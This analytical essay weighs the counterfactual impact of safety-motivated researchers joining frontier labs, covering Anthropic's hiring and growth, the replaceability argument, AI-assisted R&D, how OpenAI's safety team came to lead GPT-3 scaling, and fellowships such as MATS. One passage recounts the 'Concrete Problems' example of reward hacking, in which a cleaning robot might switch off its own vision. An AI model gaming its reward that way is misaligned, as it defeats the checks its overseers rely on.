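Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so candidates cannot show commitment by asking for less. SignalFire puts the acceptance rate for Anthropic's offers at 95%. If that is right, most of the selection must happen earlier, when people decide whether to apply and the company decides whom to make offers to. Even if an interview perfectly measured a candidate's concern about AI, it would not determine whether they later tested models for deception or made them more capable.

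In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some "responsible or positive practice". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. As chief executive, he is well placed to hear why people join, but new employees have good reason to give him a flattering answer, and he doesn't say how many named safety.

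If his strategy works, it should also shrink Anthropic's advantage. A candidate who cares about a particular safety practice has less reason to prefer Anthropic once a rival adopts it. To keep attracting people this way, Anthropic would have to stay ahead on safety or at least appear to be ahead.

### Growth and the stock market

Anthropic had about 2,500 employees when it filed confidentially to go public, according to Fortune, and 5,300 when its shares began trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates median employee tenure at about nine months. He based this on the company's age and growth rate, without internal records. If he is roughly right, half the staff joined in 2026, when Anthropic was already famous and extremely valuable.

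Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Amodei has said he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on keeping the culture good. That shows he takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show whether his efforts are working.

Growth can reduce the share of worried employees while increasing their number. To use invented percentages, if 80% of Anthropic's staff were safety-motivated when it had 300 people and only 20% are now, the number of safety-motivated employees would have risen from 240 to 1,060. The lab would have become less distinctive while employing far more of the people who fear AI.

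The listing could make the mission either more or less important to recruitment. Staff who joined at a valuation of $170 billion could hope for their stock to grow ninefold, but the same growth from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth more than $13 trillion. People hoping for a quick fortune may now prefer a younger start-up, which would make the mission a larger part of Anthropic's appeal. But publicly traded stock is easy to sell, so it is more attractive to people who want high pay without much risk.

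Anthropic's mission also has to remain believable. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and as a public benefit corporation it must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that, to sound like a normal business, the filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports critics' view that the listing will test the company's commitment to safety. More than 100 people, including former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began. If the people most afraid of AI come to see Anthropic as part of the danger, its mission will repel candidates it once attracted,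 while still appealing to engineers with milder concerns.

What employees do with their new wealth should provide better evidence than the refusals of 2025. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility of mass departures on the day of the listing, but most employees still couldn't sell most of their stock. Once they can, money will be a weaker reason to stay. Even then, a high departure rate would be hard to interpret without knowing where people went, because someone rich enough to stop working for pay might leave Anthropic to work on AI safety elsewhere.

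## What changes when one more worried researcher joins

A hire at a frontier lab can change where at least two people work: the person who gets the job and the person who would otherwise have had it. In the recruitment example, Ana and Tom are equally skilled engineers. If Ana turns down a pretraining job, the lab may give it to Tom and train much the same model on much the same schedule. If she accepts, Tom is free to join a rival.

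### The four parts of a hire's effect

The counterfactual effect of a hire is the sum of four parts:

1. **Capabilities difference:** the harm from the person's capabilities work, compared with the harm the replacement would have done in the same job.
2. **Safety difference:** how much more the person reduces risk than the replacement would have, through safety work or influence over others.
3. **Displaced candidate:** the effect of whatever the replacement does instead.
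4. **Forgone work:** the effect of whatever the person would otherwise have done, which the world loses.

As a formula, with positive numbers meaning less risk:

effect = −(C − C′) + (S − S′) + D − F

C is the harm from the person's capabilities work, and S is the benefit from their safety work and influence. C′ and S′ are the same quantities for the candidate the lab would otherwise have hired. D is the effect of that candidate's next job, and F is the effect of the work the person gives up by joining. D and F include knock-on effects, since Tom may push someone else out of a job when he joins a rival. If the lab would have left the job empty, C′, S′ and D are all zero.

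Adding the parts together requires a common unit. Suppose each year an average safety researcher does 100 points of good and an average capabilities engineer does 10 points of harm. These values are invented and based on a break-even ratio of ten, and a different ratio would change the totals.

### An ordinary engineer and a rare senior researcher

Ana is slightly more productive in the pretraining job than Tom would have been, so she does 11 points of harm where he would have done 10. She also reports problems that he would have ignored, so her safety contribution is 3 points where his would have been 1. If she hadn't taken the job, she would have written hospital software, which has no effect on AI risk. If Tom joins a rival and the rival labs end up with 0.4 more engineers in total, that adds 4 points of harm, but if he leaves AI, it adds none.

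Ruth is a senior researcher and one of the few people who can make training much cheaper. At the same lab, her capabilities work would do 300 points of harm, compared with 120 for the next-best candidate. But managers listen to her, so her influence on testing and release decisions would be worth 250 points, compared with 50 for the other candidate. If Ruth took the job, the other candidate would join a rival, which would do 40 points of harm. If she refused it, she might lead a nonprofit safety team, worth 100 points, or join a rival herself and do 150 points of net harm.

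| | Ana, if Tom joins a rival | Ana, if Tom leaves AI | Ruth, instead of a nonprofit | Ruth, instead of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities difference | −1 | −1 | −180 | −180 |
| Safety difference | +2 | +2 | +200 | +200 |
| Displaced candidate | −4 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Forgone work | 0 | 0 | −100 | +150 |
| **Total** | **−3** | **+1** | **−120** | **+130** |

Whether Ana does good or harm depends on Tom's next job, which she will probably never hear about. Ruth's effect is far larger and depends mostly on her own alternatives, which she can know something about. It also depends on her influence. If her influence were worth only 50 points more than the other candidate's, joining the lab would be slightly harmful (−20) even if she would otherwise join a rival.

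A simple model of research gives a sense of scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In a lab with 1,000 equally productive engineers, one more adds 0.1% to labour, which includes work by people and by AI. If research compute, the computing power available for experiments, stays fixed, that speeds up software progress by about 0.055%, or five hours over a year. If Ana gets the job instead of Tom and is 10% more productive than he would have been, the gain is about half an hour. If Ruth does the work of 30 average engineers and her replacement would do the work of 12, hiring her brings progress forward by about three and a half days a year.

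This supports 80,000 Hours' view, in its 2023 review of careers at AI labs, that people starting their careers probably have little direct effect, good or bad. 80,000 Hours warned more strongly against roles that make training very large models more efficient, which is Ruth's speciality. It also thought that few people below senior level could influence many specific decisions.

### The replaceability argument

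People who fear AI sometimes justify taking a capabilities job by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The lab will fill the job whoever applies.
2. The replacement would do the capabilities work about equally well.
3. The replacement would be less careful.
4. It makes little difference what the replacement does instead.
5. The worried person has nothing much better to do elsewhere.

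If all five premises are true, taking the job hardly speeds up AI and makes the lab a little more careful. The first two imply that the researcher's effect on capabilities is close to zero, and the third implies that their effect on safety is positive. The last two imply that the researcher can ignore the candidate they displace and the work they would have done elsewhere.

The third premise is less likely to hold at a safety-founded lab than elsewhere. If the lab's mission attracts worried candidates, the runner-up may be just as worried as the person hired. A careful engineer might therefore add more care at a lab with no safety mission, where the runner-up is more likely to be indifferent, but colleagues there might also be less likely to listen to the engineer.

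80,000 Hours used the replaceability argument in its early years and later apologised for how it had presented the argument. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon's true effect is smaller than 100 lives, because another surgeon would probably have performed many of the operations. But you can't infer from this how much smaller the effect is. Even if replaceability halved the effect of very harmful work, the remaining harm would still be great.

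The organisation admitted that it had sometimes suggested a worker's direct effect was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It also worried that the argument had put people off useful jobs. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn accepted counterfactual reasoning in general but found the replaceability consideration "highly suspect". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that people often misused replaceability to claim that a harmful career does no net direct harm.

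Some people make a different argument that is easily confused with replaceability. An expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* thought the incentives to do capabilities work far outweighed anything the organisation's readers could add. If so, one person's contribution would be small even if nobody replaced them. The same person might matter more in safety work, because the field is much smaller and each researcher is a larger share of it.

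### Why the replacement may not cancel the effect

The best researchers are hard to replace. 80,000 Hours pointed out that employers often struggle to hire, that some jobs would otherwise stay empty, and that the top candidate may be much better than the next. Meta's offers of $100 million suggest this is also true at frontier labs, because a company has little reason to pay that much if the runner-up is nearly as good. Meta may also have wanted to deprive its rivals of those people, so the offers may not reflect output alone. Still, the second premise is much more plausible for Ana than for Ruth.

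The first premise assumes a fixed number of jobs. Anthropic more than doubled its staff between its confidential filing and its stock-market listing, which is hard to square with that assumption. When more people want to work at frontier labs, pay should fall slightly from where it would have been, and the labs can then afford to hire more of them. In a simple labour market, the number of jobs added per extra candidate is

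d / (d + s)

When pay falls by 1%, labs increase hiring by d% and the number of willing candidates shrinks by s%. If the number of jobs is fixed, d is zero and an extra candidate adds nothing to the total. If d is 1 and s is 1.5, each extra candidate adds 0.4 of a job, the figure used for Tom. A lab that hired every sufficiently good applicant would add a full job for each one. But a lab may be unable to train and manage new people any faster, and then somebody else has to wait if it recruits Ana.

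Ana's choice also affects Tom, the candidate she displaced. If he joins a lab that takes fewer precautions, his work may do more harm there than it would have done in the job Ana took. The effect usually reverses for safety jobs, since a strong candidate who loses one may take another at a different lab or a nonprofit and still reduce risk. Counting what rejected candidates do next may therefore make capabilities jobs look worse, and safety jobs look better, than comparing only how two people would do the same job.

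Some people think harmful work is wrong even if someone else would do it equally well. 80,000 Hours noted that most moral theories that don't judge actions only by their consequences forbid harming someone who would be harmed anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman would have shot him moments later. Even someone who cares only about consequences should count the damage that harmful work may do to their own character and reputation, and the chance that others will follow their example.

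### Where a lab's early staff would have gone

The replaceability argument applies poorly to an entire lab. Each of a new lab's first hundred employees could correctly say that the lab would have been almost the same without them. But if all hundred had refused to join, the lab might not have existed. The effects of individual refusals therefore don't add up to the effect of everyone refusing, and a founder can't defend starting a company by saying that each employee was replaceable.

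The effect of founding a lab depends on where its early staff would have worked otherwise. Suppose a new lab puts 70 of its first 100 people on capabilities and 30 on safety. Without it, 30 of the 100 would have done capabilities work at an established lab, 10 would have done safety work there, 40 would have done independent safety research and 20 would have worked outside AI. If the established lab doesn't replace the people it loses, the new lab adds 40 people to capabilities work and removes 20 from safety work. If the established lab replaces them all with people from outside AI, the new lab adds 70 to capabilities and removes 10 from safety.

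The result looks better if most of the staff would otherwise have built AI elsewhere. Suppose 80 of them would have done capabilities work at the established lab, 20 would have worked outside AI, and nobody replaced the 80. Then the new lab leaves 10 fewer people doing capabilities work and 30 more doing safety research. But an established lab with money and ambitious plans would probably replace at least some of the 80.

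Without Anthropic, its founders might have kept improving OpenAI's models, or left for a university, a nonprofit or another company. Some of the first employees, who mostly came from the AI safety community, might never have worked at a frontier lab. Many later recruits came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI and would probably have worked on frontier models anyway. Anthropic may therefore have drawn a larger share of its early staff than of its later staff into frontier work they would not otherwise have done, even if the early staff cared more about safety.

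Counting staff leaves out what the company did with them. A new competitor can make other labs hurry and can give more safety researchers access to frontier models. Either effect could matter more than the first hundred people moving to the company.

### When AI writes most of the code

The value of one more researcher also depends on how much of the work still needs people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

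That leaves about 12% of changes that AI could make without a person's help. People may do more or less than 88% of the work, because an engineer might spend a minute approving one change and a week fixing another. The share of code written by AI is just as hard to interpret. In 2025, a writer for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

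AI has probably changed the pace more at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, because a lab whose AI makes researchers more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power.

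Since October, Google DeepMind's leaders have also put more weight on AI's contribution. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called AI systems' help in building their successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He might have been describing gains after the October assessment, or using a looser standard than the one in that assessment.

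In Greenblatt's formula, the effect of one more engineer depends on how AI assists the lab. If AI multiplies everyone's output equally, one more engineer in a lab of 1,000 still adds 0.1% to labour, and the lab gains the same five hours a year, though it makes more progress in those hours if it is moving faster. But if AI agents act as extra engineers who can do the same jobs as people, each human becomes a smaller part of the workforce. Doubling progress without more compute would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If agents supplied all the extra labour, another engineer would add only about 0.03% to the total, and the lab would gain less than an hour and a half a year.

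OpenAI's experience suggests that AI agents are making engineers who mostly carry out other people's instructions easier to do without, while letting people who choose good experiments direct more labour than before. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

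The agents are also poor at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars but achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. Although the test covered only one invention, the result fits the idea that AI is making Ana easier to replace but not yet Ruth.

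Computing power limits how much a new recruit adds to a lab. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. If a recruit's agents take computing power from colleagues' experiments, the lab gains less than the recruit's own output suggests. If the lab buys more computing power for each recruit, it gains more, and a worried researcher should count that extra computing power as part of the effect of joining.

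The gap between ordinary engineers and people like Ruth may not last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, though the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. If agents learn to choose and invent research ideas as well as senior staff do, even the best researcher would add little to capabilities. A researcher's influence over what the lab does with its agents could then matter much more than their own research.

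### What nobody has measured

No frontier lab has published how much better its chosen candidates are than its runners-up, though labs could compare interview scores with later performance. There are also no published studies of where rejected candidates go, or of how many extra jobs a lab creates when more good people apply. Job-movement data like SignalFire's can't show where people would have gone without the offer they accepted. 80,000 Hours suggests that candidates ask a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A lab that asked its hiring managers the same question, and asked recruits about their other offers, would have better evidence than anything now public.

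A researcher's influence on safety is harder to measure, because they may prevent a bad decision without leaving any record. A lab couldn't work out the relative value of safety and capabilities work from its own data, because that value depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much a given project changes that chance.

AI assistance makes it harder to predict what effect one more researcher will have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how their researchers spend their time and what share of the company's research budget goes to capital, because existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If it does, a worried researcher who directs AI agents on a capabilities team may do more harm than they would have before automation, and safety researchers may struggle to keep up.

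## How safety-motivated researchers came to lead scaling

Ruth, the invented researcher who could make training much cheaper, has real counterparts. OpenAI's safety team did much of the early work on making language models larger. Several of the people who led that work later founded Anthropic, and none of them seems to have decided to give up on safety.

### Dario Amodei's route to GPT-3

Dario Amodei studied physics and neuroscience, worked on speech recognition at Baidu, and spent a year at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In June 2016, he, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which tried to make AI safety respectable among ordinary machine learning researchers. They set aside scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought led to speculative arguments, and described five practical problems using the example of an office-cleaning robot.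 One was reward hacking, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. The others were harmful side effects, supervision when people can't check the robot's work often, dangerous experiments during learning, and unfamiliar surroundings.

In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among its founders that Anthropic published, one of them called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He had talked to about 20 Google Brain researchers to build support for it. He thought that its choice of problems had not held up well, but that the paper had helped establish that safety was worth taking seriously.

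Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led its safety team until 2018, when he became director of research. He later became vice president. He writes on his website that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented RLHF.

RLHF connects Amodei's safety work to his work on scaling. After the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, he wanted to try the method on language. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao quotes him as wanting a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, which OpenAI's first GPT model was not. In the founders' conversation, he called this "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Paul Christiano partly supports him in his history of the project, where he writes that a 2017 attempt to use human feedback on an older kind of language model had looked too weak to pursue. But it was not the only reason. Another founder said that the safety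 team also studied scaling because forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously, and Hao reports that OpenAI's other leaders had their own motives, including publicity.

According to Hao, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once for GPT-3. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and others preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that it would have time to make the model safe before competitors caught up. He won the argument about speed, but OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Hao reports that some of those who later left complained to board members that Altman had let them believe they had a say in such decisions when he had already made them.

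### What the scaling laws state

The case for a model as large as GPT-3 rested on research into how performance changes with size. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6.

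Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and computing power:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the computing power used for training. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on details such as how the researchers divide text into tokens. The first two formulas apply when only model size or only data limits the model's performance. The third assumes that the lab divides its computing power optimally between model size and training.

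| Quantity | Fall in loss when it doubles | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Computing power | 3% | about 1 million times |

The laws were useful to investors, despite these steeply diminishing returns, because they made improvement predictable. A lab could train a series of small, cheap models, plot their losses, and estimate how well a much larger one would do before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of a model, such as its depth compared with its width, mattered little, so a lab could improve its models by buying more chips instead of waiting for a better design.

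The laws also suggested that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3, but notes that other studies of scaling have reached different results.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The first formula implied that GPT-3's loss would be about 30% lower than GPT-2's if data was not a constraint. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish predicted continued gains from a giant model and used scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data, and Amodei designed and led the research. Nick Joseph, who leads model training at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that the founders'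 work on scaling laws "somewhat led to GPT-3".

But the laws forecast a model's loss, not what it will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei gave the example of adding two- or three-digit numbers: a model with 5 billion parameters always got the answer wrong, while one with 100 billion got it right 70% or 80% of the time. The laws were therefore more useful for deciding whether to pay for a bigger model than for foreseeing its dangers.

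### Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown

Jared Kaplan had been a physics professor for about six years when he moved into AI. Asked why, he told the other founders he had become bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei, an old friend, had kept showing him results from AI models until he was convinced. Kaplan then helped recruit Sam McCandlish, and the two of them led the research on scaling laws. Tom Brown helped write the efficient software for this work and became first author of the GPT-3 paper, sharing equal credit with three others.

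Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-law paper, which had ten authors, and five co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31. This shows how closely Anthropic's origins are tied to scaling, but it is weaker evidence that a safety mission diverted people from safety work. Amodei had a public record of safety research before he led work on capabilities, but Kaplan, who may have been partly joking, didn't mention danger when he explained why he joined. Another founder said that the whole group was excited about safety and hoped language models would help AI systems understand human values. Even so, someone who joined mainly for the science and to be with friends might have worked on scaling wherever those friends were.

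### How their roles shifted

Amodei's job changed most when OpenAI promoted him from head of a safety team to research director. The head of a safety team can spend all their time on safety, but a research director is responsible for all of the lab's research, which at OpenAI increasingly meant training large models. It makes sense for a lab to promote people who run successful projects, and for a worried researcher to accept, because seniority brings influence. The researcher may then spend more time on capabilities while remaining just as worried.

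Labs also assign people to work that is short of staff. One founder recalled that in 2016 he wanted to help with AI safety but thought he wasn't good enough at mathematics. Some people told him he would need to be excellent at decision theory, but OpenAI told him he could help with safety "by doing engineering work", and he joined. Engineering skills transfer easily between projects, so an engineer who joins for safety reasons can soon be working on whichever project most needs engineers. Daniela Amodei came to OpenAI from the payments company Stripe because she liked OpenAI's mission and thought the lab needed better management. She ended up managing several technical teams, including the one responsible for scaling.

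In other cases, safety research became useful for products, and researchers moved into product work with it. Christiano's team at OpenAI improved RLHF for language models until it seemed ready for commercial use. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and their project became a separate team. Something similar happened at Anthropic with constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using a written set of principles and learns from the criticism. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei presented the method as a way to make models safer and easier to control. He also said that many early customers were businesses that cared about predictable behaviour, so the same research helped to sell the product.

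The belief that safety research needs the best models may have had the largest effect, because it gives people a safety reason to do capabilities work. Daniela Amodei described capabilities as Anthropic's "central pillar", with safety research wrapped around every project. Her brother compared large models to a company's computers or offices, saying they were infrastructure and that what mattered was how people used them. Someone who accepts this can spend years on pretraining and see it as preparation for safety research, even though other people can use a more capable model for whatever they like.

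Amodei set a limit in 2022, saying that Anthropic needed models reasonably close to the state of the art but shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than everyone else's. That limit rises as competitors build better models. If safety researchers always need a model close to the best one, a lab must keep building better models for as long as its rivals do.

### Paul Christiano's different route

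Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, while he was a student at Berkeley. He joined OpenAI in 2017, led the early research on RLHF, and later ran its language model alignment team. He left at the start of 2021, around the time Anthropic's founders did, but returned to theoretical research and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The organisation that became METR began as one of the center's projects, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

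He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

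Christiano, an early safety researcher at OpenAI, left frontier development but still influenced it. In late 2022, he and one of Anthropic's founders discussed whether a lab should stop scaling at some point until it had solved certain safety problems. The idea developed into a series of thresholds, each requiring tests and stronger precautions. They thought other companies would be more likely to adopt it if it came from a third party, so Christiano worked it out separately. Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his.

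But he was a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and his reputation owed a lot to his work at OpenAI. He has guessed that this work, which included early language model training, put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten. His career is therefore poor evidence that someone who had never worked at a lab could have had the same influence.

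### Were they "moderate accelerationists"?

One critic of Anthropic argues that its founders were in effect "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI and used safety to justify it. On this view, they scaled GPT faster than some of their colleagues wanted, published their methods for competitors to read, and then started another company in the race. The critic grants that many of them cared about safety, but thinks nothing they achieved on safety could make up for the time lost.

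Hao's account gives this reading some support. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there about the benefits of scaling language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. Christiano also thinks the argument about scaling is stronger than the one about RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that "the big argument for negative impact" comes from safety-motivated people helping to train language models.

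The main defence of these researchers is that scaling would have happened without them. Others would probably have found the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues cited earlier studies that had found similar patterns, and noted that another team had published similar predictions by the time their own paper appeared. Other companies were also building larger models before GPT-3. Nvidia had trained one with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion.

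It is less clear that anyone else would soon have made the jump to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. According to Hao, after GPT-3 appeared, Google's head of AI research wanted to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them. In March 2022, Amodei said of such models that it "seems like everyone has one", and mentioned examples from China, South Korea and Israel. That could mean that GPT-3 was inevitable, or that its success encouraged others to copy it. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Nobody has good evidence for a particular number, but the founders probably had more effect on when companies were willing to spend heavily than on when researchers discovered the scaling laws.

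Another defence is that careful people should understand scaling before careless people do. This has some merit, since researchers who know what is coming can prepare for it and warn others. But the benefit is much smaller if they publish what they learn right away. OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper that May, so its competitors soon had most of the same information.

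Some people at OpenAI also worried about a "hardware overhang". If researchers delay building large models while chips keep improving, someone may later scale up suddenly, leaving society less time to adjust. Christiano thinks this effect was real and guesses that it mattered more than all the extra safety work researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. The critic replies that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so scaling early may not use up the overhang. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety start-up Conjecture rejects both the overhang argument and the claim that others would soon do the same work, saying that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities isn't enough. That seems a reasonable standard for people who think AI could kill everyone, though a plausible case for slowing down should have to meet it too.

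### The problem with famous careers

These careers are well known because GPT-3 worked and Anthropic became very valuable. A safety researcher who moved to a failed capabilities project would attract much less attention, as would one who spent ten years testing models. Looking only at people who became famous for scaling therefore makes the move from safety to capabilities seem more common and more consequential than it usually is.

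The founders were also friends who recruited each other, worked on the same projects and left together. If Amodei had stayed in safety research, some of the others might have too, so their careers are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

*Concrete Problems* provides a slightly fairer sample, because its six authors published safety research before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. Four of them worked at OpenAI. Amodei went on to lead scaling, and Christiano believes that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Christiano worked mainly on alignment, and Chris Olah became known for interpretability. That is an even split, but among only four people, all unusually prominent. A better test would be to list everyone on OpenAI's safety team in 2018, including little-known members, and record what each person worked on in every later year.

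## Fellowships and student groups as routes into frontier labs

Anthropic's founders came to AI safety through friends and a few jobs at Google and OpenAI. People starting out now have a more organised route. Many join a student group or take an introductory course, then apply for a fellowship, which is a paid research placement of a few months under an experienced mentor. Charitable funders support these programmes because they want more people working on safety, but critics worry that the programmes also train engineers for the labs' capabilities teams.

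### From a reading group to a job

Gabriel Wu followed most of this route to OpenAI, where he works on alignment. As a new student at Harvard, he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss threats to humanity's survival, according to Bergal (2026) in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. He went to a long workshop in California, took a bootcamp on interpretability, applied for an internship at Redwood Research, and became director of Harvard's student AI safety group. He later worked with the Alignment Research Center and applied to labs, and several people persuaded him to choose OpenAI. Wu gives much of the credit to the students who ran the group, who kept pressing him to apply for things.

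The best-known fellowship is MATS, which Ryan Kidd helps run. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it had recently accepted about 4% or 5% of applicants. Fellows spend about 12 weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London, and some stay on for several more months to finish a paper. A fellowship can provide the three things Kidd said people need to get safety jobs: a finished piece of research with their name on it, enough technical skill, and a reference from somebody employers trust.

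Many of the mentors work at frontier labs, including Ethan Perez and Samuel Marks at Anthropic. They can help choose the fellows, watch them do research for months, and recommend the best ones to colleagues. An alumnus quoted in MATS's 2024 alumni report was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. This person hoped to do useful alignment research and gain engineering experience at a frontier lab, and also mentioned career capital and savings.

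Fellows mentored by a lab researcher don't always go on to work at a lab. Marius Hobbhahn worked under Hubinger at MATS and then founded Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI models for deception. He told Bergal that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS.

People don't always take these steps in order, either. One researcher looked up 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that about a fifth had done at least one other fellowship. Nearly as many did another fellowship afterwards (72) as beforehand (80), which suggests that a single fellowship often isn't enough to get someone a job.

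### How much student groups matter

Bergal works for Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, on a team that pays for much of this training and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023, the team surveyed 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. A university group appeared on 25% of the lists, 80,000 Hours on 20%, and MATS on 2%. The answers mostly reflect the years from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had just started.

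Bergal acknowledges that the survey may be skewed. The team found some respondents through the organisations it was trying to evaluate, and respondents may have thought of programmes they knew the team funded.

A more basic limitation is that the survey asked people already in the field how they got there, so it can't show what happens to the average member of a student group. Suppose 1,000 students pass through such groups, of whom 80 go into safety work and 200 into capabilities work. A survey of safety researchers would cover only the 80, which would make the groups look successful. Bergal's respondents included employees of AI labs, but she doesn't report their answers separately or say which teams they worked on.

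Kidd wrote in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that, from MATS's perspective, it "seems quite wrong" to describe student clubs as the main way into alignment work and their members as fairly typical science and engineering students. Only about 20% of MATS fellows are undergraduates, and the median fellow is 27. But a fellow with a doctorate may have joined a student group years earlier. Kidd helped run one during his physics PhD, and when Bergal asked what had mattered most to his career, he put that first.

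### Where fellows end up

Most of the data on fellows' careers come from MATS, which surveyed its alumni in early to mid 2024 and later followed up with a smaller group. The researcher who collected the 647 profiles also estimated how many of those people worked at frontier labs. MATS published a newer figure in its call for applications for summer 2026.

| Evidence | People covered | In safety work | In capabilities work, or at a lab outside safety |
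|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 | 49% employed, 29% independent | 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS follow-up, December 2024 | 18 | 61% full-time, 22% partly | One person, at a frontier lab |
| Profiles from nine fellowships | 647 | No figure | About 4.5%, at frontier labs |
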